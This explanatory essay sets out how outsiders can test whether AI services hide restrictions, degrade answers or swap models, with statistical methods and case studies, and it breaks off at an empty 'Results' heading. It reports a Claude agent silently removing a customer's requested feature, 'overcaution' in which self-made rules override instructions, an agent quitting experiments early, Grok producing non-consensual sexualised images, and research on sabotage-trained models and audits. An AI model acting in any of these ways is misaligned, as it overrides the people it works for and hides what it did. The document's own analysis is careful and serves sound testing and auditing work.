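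A user could also meet the limit without noticing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable 5 normally succeeds at 80% of difficult programming tasks and that the limit cuts this to 60% for the tasks it affects. The success rate across all requests would fall by 0.006 percentage points, which is too little to measure. A single bad answer wouldn't prove that the limit was in force, because the unrestricted model also fails one time in five.

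A tester is much more likely to detect a restriction if they send only tasks on the restricted topic. With about 80 answers from the restricted model and 80 from the unrestricted one, a standard test would detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% about four times in five. The unrestricted answers are hard to get, because a provider that hides a restriction won't supply a copy of the model without it.

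### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester matches each task on the restricted topic with a twin that is as similar as possible in length, format and difficulty but falls outside the restriction. One task might ask for software that spreads the training of a language model over a hundred machines, and its twin for software that does the same for a weather simulation. The tester sends both in random order, using the same account, channel and settings. An automatic check, or someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test, grades the results.

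Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs, and the model succeeds at 80 of the weather tasks and 60 of the training tasks. Pairs in which both tasks succeeded or both failed don't show whether the topic matters. The remaining pairs might be 28 in which only the weather task succeeded and 8 in which only the training task did. If the topic made no difference, each of these 36 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would happen by chance about once in 800 tests.

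Such a result would show that the topic matters, but a restriction may not be the cause. Training tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen fewer examples of them. To check, an evaluator can give the same pairs to another provider's model. If that model succeeds at 75% of the weather tasks and 70% of the training tasks, then 5 points of the original 20-point gap are probably due to difficulty, and 15 remain unexplained.

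Comparing against a second model still leaves some doubt. The second model may be better at the restricted topic, or its provider may limit the same topic. Fable 5's twin, Mythos 5, would have been a much better comparison if Anthropic had left the limit off it, but only vetted partners could use it. The wording of a task can also trigger a safeguard other than the one being tested. A paired test cannot distinguish a limit that software applies to each request from one trained into the weights, because both lower the same score. Finally, the provider might recognise the tester and serve the account differently.

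Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned tests of seven AI services before the November 2026 midterm elections. The tests included four questions asked in both English and Spanish, for races in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 32% of the Spanish voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Because the questions matched, harder questions in Spanish can't explain the gap. It could come from stricter safeguards in Spanish, weaker language skills or a search tool that found fewer pages. The figures also combine refusals with errors and blanks, so they don't show how much of the gap came from a restriction.

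### Grok and the reach of a promise

Announced restrictions are easier to test, as Reuters did with Grok in January 2026. The chatbot had caused an outcry by producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Grok's developer, xAI, first limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that the separate Grok app still made images for anyone. On 14 January X announced wider restrictions.

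Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the chatbot. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told it that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. According to a fuller text of the Reuters story, published as Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, from 14 to 16 January, and 29 of 43 in the second, on 27 and 28 January.

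The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. This control showed that other companies' safeguards catch such requests, so cunning or ambiguous wording could not explain Grok's answers. The first round began on the day of the announcement, when X might still have been rolling out the change, but that was a much weaker explanation for the results of the second round two weeks later.

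Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds. A gap of this size would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if nothing had changed, so it is weak evidence that a restriction had started to work. Reuters asked whether xAI had altered anything between the rounds and got no answer.

The failures were also hard to interpret. Grok did not produce the requested image in 24 cases, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave no response, returned a generic error or made a picture of somebody else. An error might come from a safeguard or a fault, so a tester who counts every failure as a refusal will overstate how well a restriction works.

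Reuters' test shows that X broke its promise only if that promise covered the Grok chatbot as well as Grok's public posts on X. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) described measures to stop the chatbot from undressing images of real people. If X promised that much, the test refuted it. But according to Reuters, the changes blocked such images in Grok's public posts, where the flood of them had subsided, and the reporters got their images from the chatbot. If X promised only to restrict the public posts, it may have kept its promise and left most of the problem in place.

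X also promised further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but did not name them. The reporters worked from the United States and Britain, and their results could not show whether X had broken this part of the promise, because nobody outside the company knew which places it covered. A regulator who wants to check such a commitment should ask the company for a list of the places it covers.

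### Election answers and the developer interface

The same problem came up in the IFPG study. McQue (2026) reported on the study for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published on 2 November, the day before the elections. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and by late October had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

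Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. In 2024, election officials and researchers tested chatbots and found many false answers about voting, and Meta dismissed the results on similar grounds (Fortune, 2024).

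Anthropic's objection is reasonable within limits. Anthropic had recently updated the Claude.ai system prompt to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice, and API requests don't automatically include that prompt. So an API test can't show what a voter sees in the app, nor can an app test show what a voter sees in another company's product built on the API. IFPG's internal comparison is the right kind of evidence for connecting API and app results. To be convincing, it would need to use the same questions on the same days, report the results for each channel separately, and be repeated after Anthropic changed the app's instructions.

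NPR also ran a small test, asking five chatbots about races in New York. The reporters posed as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn concerned about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York opposed to gun regulations. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but not to the independent. Gemini did not give a list to any of the three voters.

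This was close to a paired test, but the three voters differed in more than their politics. Each cared about a different issue, and one lived in another part of the state, so NPR could not tell which difference mattered. The independent's lists may have been missing because of a rule about neutrality, or just because it is hard to match candidates to a worry about prices that every candidate claims to share.

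OpenAI replied that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations on Claude.ai. Both replies concern how many voters get such lists, which a handful of prompts cannot measure. They don't rebut the finding that a chatbot can list candidates after first declining to recommend any. If a company promises that its chatbot never recommends candidates, one authenticated list from the channel the promise covers disproves it. If the company promises only that this is rare, a tester needs to count failures among requests like those real users send, and the company has much better access to those requests than anyone outside.

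## What user reports can and cannot show

Suspicions about a model usually begin when users feel that its answers have got worse. Users can notice a real fault before anyone else because together they send far more varied requests than any tester. They also complain when nothing has changed, so a surge of complaints is evidence of a change but doesn't prove one.

### How much a surge is worth

The weight of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of weeks contain a real change to a model, and that complaints surge in 80% of those weeks and in 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 weeks, 100 contain a change, and 80 of those have a surge. Of the 900 weeks without a change, 270 have a surge. Only 80 of the 350 surges coincide with a change, so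 a surge raises the probability of a change from 10% to about 23%.

The likelihood ratio here is 80 divided by 30, or about 2.7. Multiplying the odds before the surge, 1 to 9, by this ratio gives odds of 2.7 to 9 after it, which is the same answer. In this example, a quiet week lowers the probability of a change to about 3%.

Evidence that rarely appears without a change raises the probability of one much more. Suppose a user also posts a prompt that worked every time last week and now nearly always fails, and that such a post is 20 times as likely if the model has changed as if it hasn't. The probability then rises from 23% to about 86%. Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so a hundred people repeating one viral post add almost nothing to the evidence from the original.

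### Why people complain when nothing has changed

Random variation alone gives many users a run of failures. If a model fails at one task in five and a million people each give it ten tasks, about 6,400 people will see it fail at six or more. Each of them has good reason to think something is wrong, and a few hundred posts are enough to look like a trend.

Users' tasks also get harder. Someone who trusts a model after a month of small jobs may hand it a large project, and a programmer's codebase grows as the work goes on. The model then fails more often, even though it hasn't changed.

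Novelty also fades, and people who at first noticed what a new model could do that the old one couldn't begin to notice its mistakes after the first weeks. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a collection of complaints from the forum Hacker News, found users in September saying that models felt quietly worse than a few months earlier. The article argues that nobody can prove this because providers change what they serve without notice. Users who rely on memory can't prove it, but a user who had saved the earlier answers could at least test it.

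When a viral post says a model is failing, its readers test the model, and those who find a fault are much more likely to post than those who find nothing. Complaints made before the first viral post are therefore stronger evidence than complaints made after it.

Users may notice a real change in the service but wrongly attribute it to the model, when it came from a new system prompt or default setting in the app.

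### When users were right

Users of Claude began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company had trouble distinguishing the first reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three infrastructure bugs. Its evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

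One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a digest of InfoQ's report. The share was far smaller for most of the month. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's statement that a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected from 5 August to 4 September, with the impact increasing from 29 August.

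Users can notice a fault that is too small to show up in an evaluation. Suppose a bug ruins 1% of requests. On a 500-question test, a model that normally scores 80% would drop to about 79.2%, which is well within random variation. But if the bug occurs at random, a programmer who sends 200 requests a week has an 87% chance of hitting it at least once that week.

Some users accused Anthropic of weakening the model to save computing power. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The complaints were good evidence of a fault, but they couldn't show whether it was intentional.

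In September 2025, some ChatGPT users made a more specific complaint, that another model was answering some of their messages even though they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced at the start of the month that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which made the claim more plausible. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router that switched models for individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics. The users had named a mechanism that the company could confirm or deny, whereas a complaint that answers "feel worse" gives a company much less to check.

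The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 had several causes at once. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort and limited the length of responses. It also shipped an update on 26 March that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the update deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

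Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

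The symptoms were the best clue to the fault. Users described forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, and some reached their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes was due to the same bug. Fading novelty can make a model seem duller, but it wouldn't explain reaching the limits sooner. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback from inside the app or posted specific, reproducible examples. The API was unaffected, so a user could have traced the fault to the app by sending the same tasks through both.

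### The sabotage dispute of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who had once worked for Anthropic on contract, posted on X that Claude models used for research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". He meant machine learning research, according to Pearl's *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026). He had built a tool, DoNotSabotage, that sent such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), and other developers soon added their own evidence.

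People were quick to believe the claim, partly because Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's help with AI research for two days in June. That history makes another hidden limit more plausible than at a company with a clean record, but a particular piece of bad code is no better as evidence of one, because ordinary mistakes also produce bad code.

#### The Retro Diffusion comparison

Astropulse, the developer of the pixel-art generator Retro Diffusion, was sceptical of Schirano's post and then tried the comparison on his own project. He posted pictures from two image models. Those from the model he had built with Claude's help looked worse after 24,000 training steps than those from a model built with Google's Gemini Neon did after only 4,000.

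虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists what an audit of the code found. Claude had frozen the part of the model that handles text, against an explicit instruction. It had not stored the numerical versions of the captions as instructed, so the software recalculated them at every step. It had also set up gradient accumulation, which combines the results of several small batches before each weight update, in a way that repeated the work four to six times per step.

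These are serious faults, and anyone with the code and the instructions could check them. But gradient accumulation is a standard way to train on a graphics card with too little memory, and coding agents from every developer sometimes ignore instructions. The step counts are also hard to compare, since a step in one program may process several times as many images as a step in the other.

To isolate the effect of the agent, a tester would give Claude and Neon the same written specification, pictures and starting code. Each would build the model perhaps ten times in fresh sessions, with the same computing time for training. People who did not know which agent had built which model would then rate each model's pictures. Even a clear win for Neon would show only that Neon was better at this task. To show that Claude does worse *because* the task is machine learning, the tester would also need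 to run a paired test with tasks from another field.

#### The Keeper logs

Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating company Keeper, accused Claude of adding rules that ignored users' stated skin-tone preferences and of sabotaging a model that estimated IQ. He published extracts from the company's Claude and Slack logs. In one, by Pearl's reading, an agent seemed to agree to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal. Kozloski concluded that Claude had made its own moral rules and laundered them through the agents working under it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

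If the extracts are accurate and complete, they are better evidence of misconduct than the Retro Diffusion pictures, because they show an agent undoing a customer's instruction without saying so. But they are poor evidence for Schirano's claim, because a dating service doesn't compete with Anthropic, and Claude's training might make it hesitate over race and IQ in any kind of program.

Keeper could test whether the subject was the cause by asking for a skin-tone filter in twenty fresh sessions and a hair-colour filter in twenty more, using the same code and wording. If Claude reliably built the hair-colour filter but kept removing the skin-tone filter, the subject would be the likely cause. If it removed both, the more likely cause would be the project's instructions or Claude's handling of long tasks.

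#### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied to Schirano on 25 November that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time". Two days later he wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He added that some of the circulating screenshots came from an outdated Fable 5 system card. Anthropic did limit some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, and announced the limit at launch.

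Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude follows too rigidly the rules it set itself during a long task. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports him as saying that this was not specific to machine learning and also occurred in Opus 5.5, which did not have the training limit. He asked affected users to send their session IDs, which Claude Code displays when they type /status.

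Outsiders can't check what Anthropic trained Claude to do, but they can test the overcaution explanation. If it is right, the problem should appear in long tasks outside machine learning, and in Opus 5.5 as well as Fable 5.2. It should also become rarer when someone deletes the rules Claude has written and restarts the task. Keeper could run that last test on the session it complained about, if it saved the files. A positive result would explain the behaviour but not excuse it, because the customer would still have paid for an agent that overrode its instructions without saying so.

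Ordinary model behavior can also look like sabotage or a hidden restriction. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, points out that AI companies train their models to make decisions without constantly asking the user. When Breunig ran some unusual experiments with Claude, an offhand remark could lead it to change many variables on the next run without saying so. GPT and GLM models caused similar trouble. Written instructions to freeze the variables and change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. That would be surprising if Claude were trying to ruin the work. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites the system card's finding that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user whose agent gave up that early could easily suspect a hidden limit.

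#### A first experiment

In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran the first controlled test. Du kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only what Claude Code was told about its output. One version gave just the task. A second also said that the code would become training data for a new model, and a third said both this and that no human would review the code. The main task was to write GPU kernels, small programs for graphics chips. A kernel passed if it compiled, gave correct results on new inputs and ran faster than the standard PyTorch version.

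In the first run, with eight kinds of task, the pass rate fell from 92% with the plain instruction to 69% with the full framing. This is weaker evidence for the sabotage claim than it looked, because the sessions had a 20-minute limit. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports that 39% of sessions with the full framing ran out of time, and 5% of the plain ones. Of the seven that timed out after saving a kernel, five had produced one that passed. In a larger run with 36 kinds of task, the gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better.

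Du later extended the study to 855 sessions and added a framing in which a staff engineer would review every line. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) summarises the results. With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten kernels passed under every framing. Under the framing that nobody would review the code, sessions took 25% longer and used 22% more turns. In a second task, Claude Code repaired a planted bug in a small language model's training script in all 162 sessions.

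The study is good evidence against one version of the accusation, that Claude does worse work when it learns that the code will help train a new model and nobody will check it. Du notes that Claude did more work in those sessions, whereas one would expect a model holding back to do less. But every framing, including the plain one, used a machine learning task. If Claude did all machine learning work badly, the results would be equally poor in every group and the comparison would show no difference. The high pass rates make a large effect of that kind unlikely on these tasks, which Du had selected from a narrow range. The experiment also used Opus 5.5, so it can't settle complaints about Fable 5.2.

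The public evidence supports a narrower charge than Schirano's, which is that Claude sometimes departs from instructions without telling the user. Anthropic comes close to admitting this in its own account of overcaution. Nobody has published a comparison showing that Claude does this more often in machine learning than in other work, or evidence that Anthropic intended it.

### Confessions and accusations by models

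Schirano reported that Claude "will admit 'it was a mistake'" when challenged. Such admissions prove very little, although many people treated them as proof. The model generates its explanation by predicting text, as it does for any other answer, and the conversation now includes an angry accusation. The model also has at best limited access to the calculations behind its earlier choice.

Breunig observes that a model will almost always apologise after a long, disappointing session, even if its choice was a good one. He suggests pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work, and predicts that it will give in. The posted confessions lack this control experiment. If a model confesses 95% of the time when it has sabotaged the work and 90% of the time when it hasn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. A confession would then raise the estimated probability of sabotage from 5%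 to 5.3%.

A denial should be treated the same way. Breunig quotes Anthropic's system card on the company's "constitution", a document describing the values it wants Claude to have. Mythos 5.2 endorsed the constitution, but added in every response that nobody should trust the endorsement, because the model had been trained on the document.

Asking a model why it did something can still provide a lead. The answer may point to a forgotten instruction hundreds of lines earlier, and the user can then check the log for it. Users who follow Arbus's advice to ask Claude for the rules it has made also need to check the list against the log, since it may be incomplete or invented.

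Audits by a second model can mislead in a different way, because a model told to look for sabotage will tend to describe ordinary inefficiency as sabotage. After the first comparison, Astropulse had Gemini Neon examine his other projects. He reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that removing its changes made the software run 1.6 times faster. Others could repeat the speed measurement, but it doesn't establish the intent that "spiked" implies, since most code that nobody has optimised can be made faster.

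In a fair audit, Neon would review code written by Claude, itself, other models and human programmers, without being told who wrote what, and would be asked only to list the defects. If Neon found as many suspicious slowdowns in its own code as in Claude's, the audit would not be evidence against Claude.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers used controls of this kind to check their own auditing methods. A human working with an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The audit flagged all three saboteurs and neither harmless model. With only two harmless models, though, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 78%, by the formula used earlier for failed requests. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they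 were doing.

Watching what a model does is better than asking it. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models research tasks with opportunities for sabotage, but didn't prompt them to take those opportunities. The researchers also placed the models partway through work where sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it.

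### Turning complaints into evidence

A user who suspects that a model has changed can make the complaint far more useful by following a few steps, the first of which has to happen before anything goes wrong.

1. Save a baseline. Keep ten or twenty typical prompts with the complete outputs, any files the model used, and an automatic check of the result where possible.

2. Record the conditions. Note the date, time and time zone, the channel, the app's version, the exact model name, the reasoning effort and any standing instructions. Save the request or session identifier, with which the provider can look up what its servers did. On the API, save the reason given for stopping too, because a visible refusal or fallback may explain everything.

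3. Change one thing at a time. To test for a change over time, rerun the old prompts with the old files and settings. To test whether a topic matters, change only the topic, as in a paired test. Start each run in a fresh session, so that rules or mistakes from an earlier one can't carry over.

4. Repeat every run. If a model succeeds 80% of the time, two single runs will have different results about one time in three even when nothing has changed. Two failures in ten runs before and six in ten after would still be weak evidence, since chance alone gives a gap that large about one time in six. With four failures in twenty before and twelve in twenty after, the figure is about one in 45.

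5. Add controls. Run the same prompts on another provider's model, ideally one whose weights the tester holds and can keep fixed. If both models do worse than before, the tester's own files or checks have probably changed.

6. Keep the purpose of the test out of sight. In Du's first kernel run, comments in the checking script described what the study was about, and Claude Code could have read them. File names can give a test away too.

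7. Grade the outputs blind. Remove the dates and model names, shuffle the answers and give them to someone who doesn't know which is which. Ignore the agent's own report that the work succeeded. Zafar recommends a separate category for checks that did not finish, so that nobody counts them as passes. Record time and cost separately from quality, since a slow session that hits a limit can look like bad work.

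8. Publish all the runs, including those that found nothing, with the prompts, outputs and full logs. Remove private data first, and send the identifiers to the provider. Other users can then repeat the test on their own accounts, and their results will be independent in a way that replies to a viral post are not.

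## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A model with published weights often has many hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 hosts for DeepSeek-V3/R1 among the 29 that a Chinese routing service listed in late 2025. Each host chooses its own precision, software and settings, and has a reason to cut costs. To check a host, a customer can download the reference weights and compare that model's answers with the host's. Claude's users could not do this because its weights are not published.

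### Measuring the gap between two sets of answers

Many audits of hosts compare benchmark scores. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) objects that these audits usually look only at the model's most probable answers to short questions. Such audits can miss a change in how often the model gives its other answers, which matters because most customers get randomly sampled text. Gao and colleagues therefore designed a test that compares whole distributions of answers.

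The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to the reference weights, and collects several completions of each prompt from both. A completion is the text a model writes in reply. The tester then estimates how far apart the two distributions are, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel, *k*, which is a formula that scores how similar two completions are. If *y* and *y′* are independent completions from the reference model, and *z* and *z′* are independent completions from the API, then

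MMD² = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where E is the average over everything the models might write. The first two terms measure how much each model's completions resemble one another, and the last measures how much the API's completions resemble the reference model's. If the API serves the reference model, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. (Gao and colleagues call this squared quantity simply the MMD.) In practice the tester averages over the completions collected, compares only completions of the same prompt, and never pairs a completion with itself.

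The simplest kernel is exact match, which gives 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model, when prompted for a colour, returns "blue" 90% of the time and "green" 10%, while the API returns "blue" 60% of the time and "green" 40%. Two reference completions match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two API completions with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One completion from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The squared MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. With this kernel, the squared MMD always equals the sum of the squared differences in the completions' probabilities, here 0.3² + 0.3².

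Exact match works badly for longer text because even one model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. If no completions match, the tester learns nothing. The most powerful kernel in Gao and colleagues' experiments was based on Hamming distance. It lines up two completions and counts the positions where they have the same token or character. For example, "The old bank closed" and "the new bank closed" match at three of four words. Counting partial matches lets the test detect differences from a handful of samples.

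The Hamming kernel can miss differences between models because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. Each word is "yes" half the time in both models, so the Hamming MMD is zero, although the models never give the same answer. Exact match would detect the difference easily. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the changes that hosts are likely to make, such as quantization, usually also alter the word frequencies at individual positions.

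### Setting the threshold

Two samples from the same model also differ slightly by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. The tester can estimate this by simulation, drawing both samples from the reference model, calculating the MMD, and repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these comparisons exceed.

In the colour example, suppose the tester collects 50 answers each from the API and the reference model, then computes the squared MMD by adding up the squared differences between the observed shares. Two samples from the reference model would differ by six or more "blue" answers about 7% of the time, and by seven or more about 3% of the time. The tester can keep false alarms below 5% by rejecting the API only when the gap is at least seven, which corresponds to a squared MMD of at least 0.039. The API with the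 60/40 split would be rejected about 98% of the time.

The alternative is permutation, which needs no extra samples from the reference model. The tester mixes the 100 answers, splits them at random into two piles of 50, and calculates the MMD between the piles. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the one between the API's answers and the reference model's. If the API serves the reference model, both sets of answers come from the same distribution, so their MMD should be similar to the shuffled ones.

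Small differences take many more samples to detect. If the API answered "blue" 88% of the time instead of 90%, the squared MMD would be only 0.0008. The tester would need about 3,800 answers from each side to detect this four times in five, compared with about 30 for the 60/40 split. The random error in an observed share shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the difference between the models roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Using many prompts helps because small differences add up across prompts.

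### What the test can detect

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia in one of five languages, and collected an average of 10 completions per prompt from each side. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later.)

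The test also detected fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected replacement with a model from another family 100% of the time. It distinguished between closely related models, such as the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, about three times in four.

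The test's power varies widely around the median, depending on the model. APIs often return text rather than tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which lowers the power. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the longer version of the same paper, reports that the character-based test always caught an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B but caught an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 7% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate for that model. Extra samples can recover some of the lost power. Going from 10 to 50 completions per prompt raised the power against an 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%, and an audit of that size would still have cost less than $5.

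### The audit of Llama hosts in summer 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. They used the 25 Wikipedia prompts for every model, and added 20 programming tasks and 20 general instructions for the two smaller ones. They collected about 10 completions per prompt. The most expensive test cost $0.93. Running all three sets of prompts at the cheapest endpoint cost under two cents.

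To reduce the chance of wrongly failing a host, the researchers compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and rejected it only if it differed from both at a 1% false alarm rate. They also repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected it.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. If every endpoint had served the model it named, a 1% false alarm rate would have produced about 0.3 failures, so luck cannot explain the result. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and Amazon, Groq and Fireworks also had failures. The paper's detailed results and its summary both list 11 failures, ten of them the same. The eleventh is Replicate's Llama-3 70B in the detailed results and Amazon's in the summary, which corrects for running several tests.

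A pass was much less informative for the small models than for the large ones. *Model Equality Testing* reports how often the full audit procedure rejected copies that the researchers had altered themselves:

| Altered copy | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Watermarked | 12% | 45% | 50% | 6% |

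The endpoints that passed were therefore very unlikely to be serving 4-bit copies like the ones in the experiment. But a host could have served an 8-bit copy of either small model and nearly always passed. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two hosts that had disclosed a change of this kind (quantization, in its case). The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and says that nobody shared the results with any host before publication.

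Failing the test did not necessarily mean worse answers. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B failed but solved 68% of the programming tasks, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. Perplexity's version solved 6%. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights, by MMD, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Perplexity's samples were unusually alike, which suggests it may have used a less random sampling setting.

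These results are now more than two years old and are weak evidence of what the same companies serve today. Later audits have used other methods. For *DiFR* (November 2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and checked each token against the one their own copy would have chosen. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more.

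A larger audit suggests that outright substitution is much rarer than differences in configuration. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models through OpenRouter, for $7.20 in total. It compared each endpoint's one-word answers with those from other hosts of the same model, and 22 endpoints differed. Of those, 18 still resembled the advertised model more than any other. Only one endpoint clearly served a different model, Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

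### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. It has five steps:

1. Send 100 different prompts to the API and save one response to each.

2. Run each prompt through the reference model 100 times.

3. Score every response with the reference model. At each position, the model puts all possible next tokens in order of probability, so the most probable token has rank 1. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the response. A response made up entirely of the most probable tokens scores 0, and surprising tokens raise the score.

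4. For each prompt, find where the API's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 73 of them and lower than the other 27, its rank is 0.73. A random draw settles ties.

5. Test whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the reference model, its response comes from the same distribution as the reference responses and is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should be uniform between 0 and 1. A damaged model that keeps choosing unusual tokens will produce too many ranks near 1, and a host that uses too low a temperature will produce too many near 0.

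For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the *n* ranks from smallest to largest, *r*<sub>(1)</sub> to *r*<sub>(*n*)</sub>, and measures how far they are from even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub>]²

With 100 ranks spaced perfectly evenly between 0 and 1, ω² is about 0.0008. For an honest API, ω² exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time. If the ranks were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, ω² would be about 8.3, and the tester would easily reject the hypothesis that the API serves the model it names.

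#### Results

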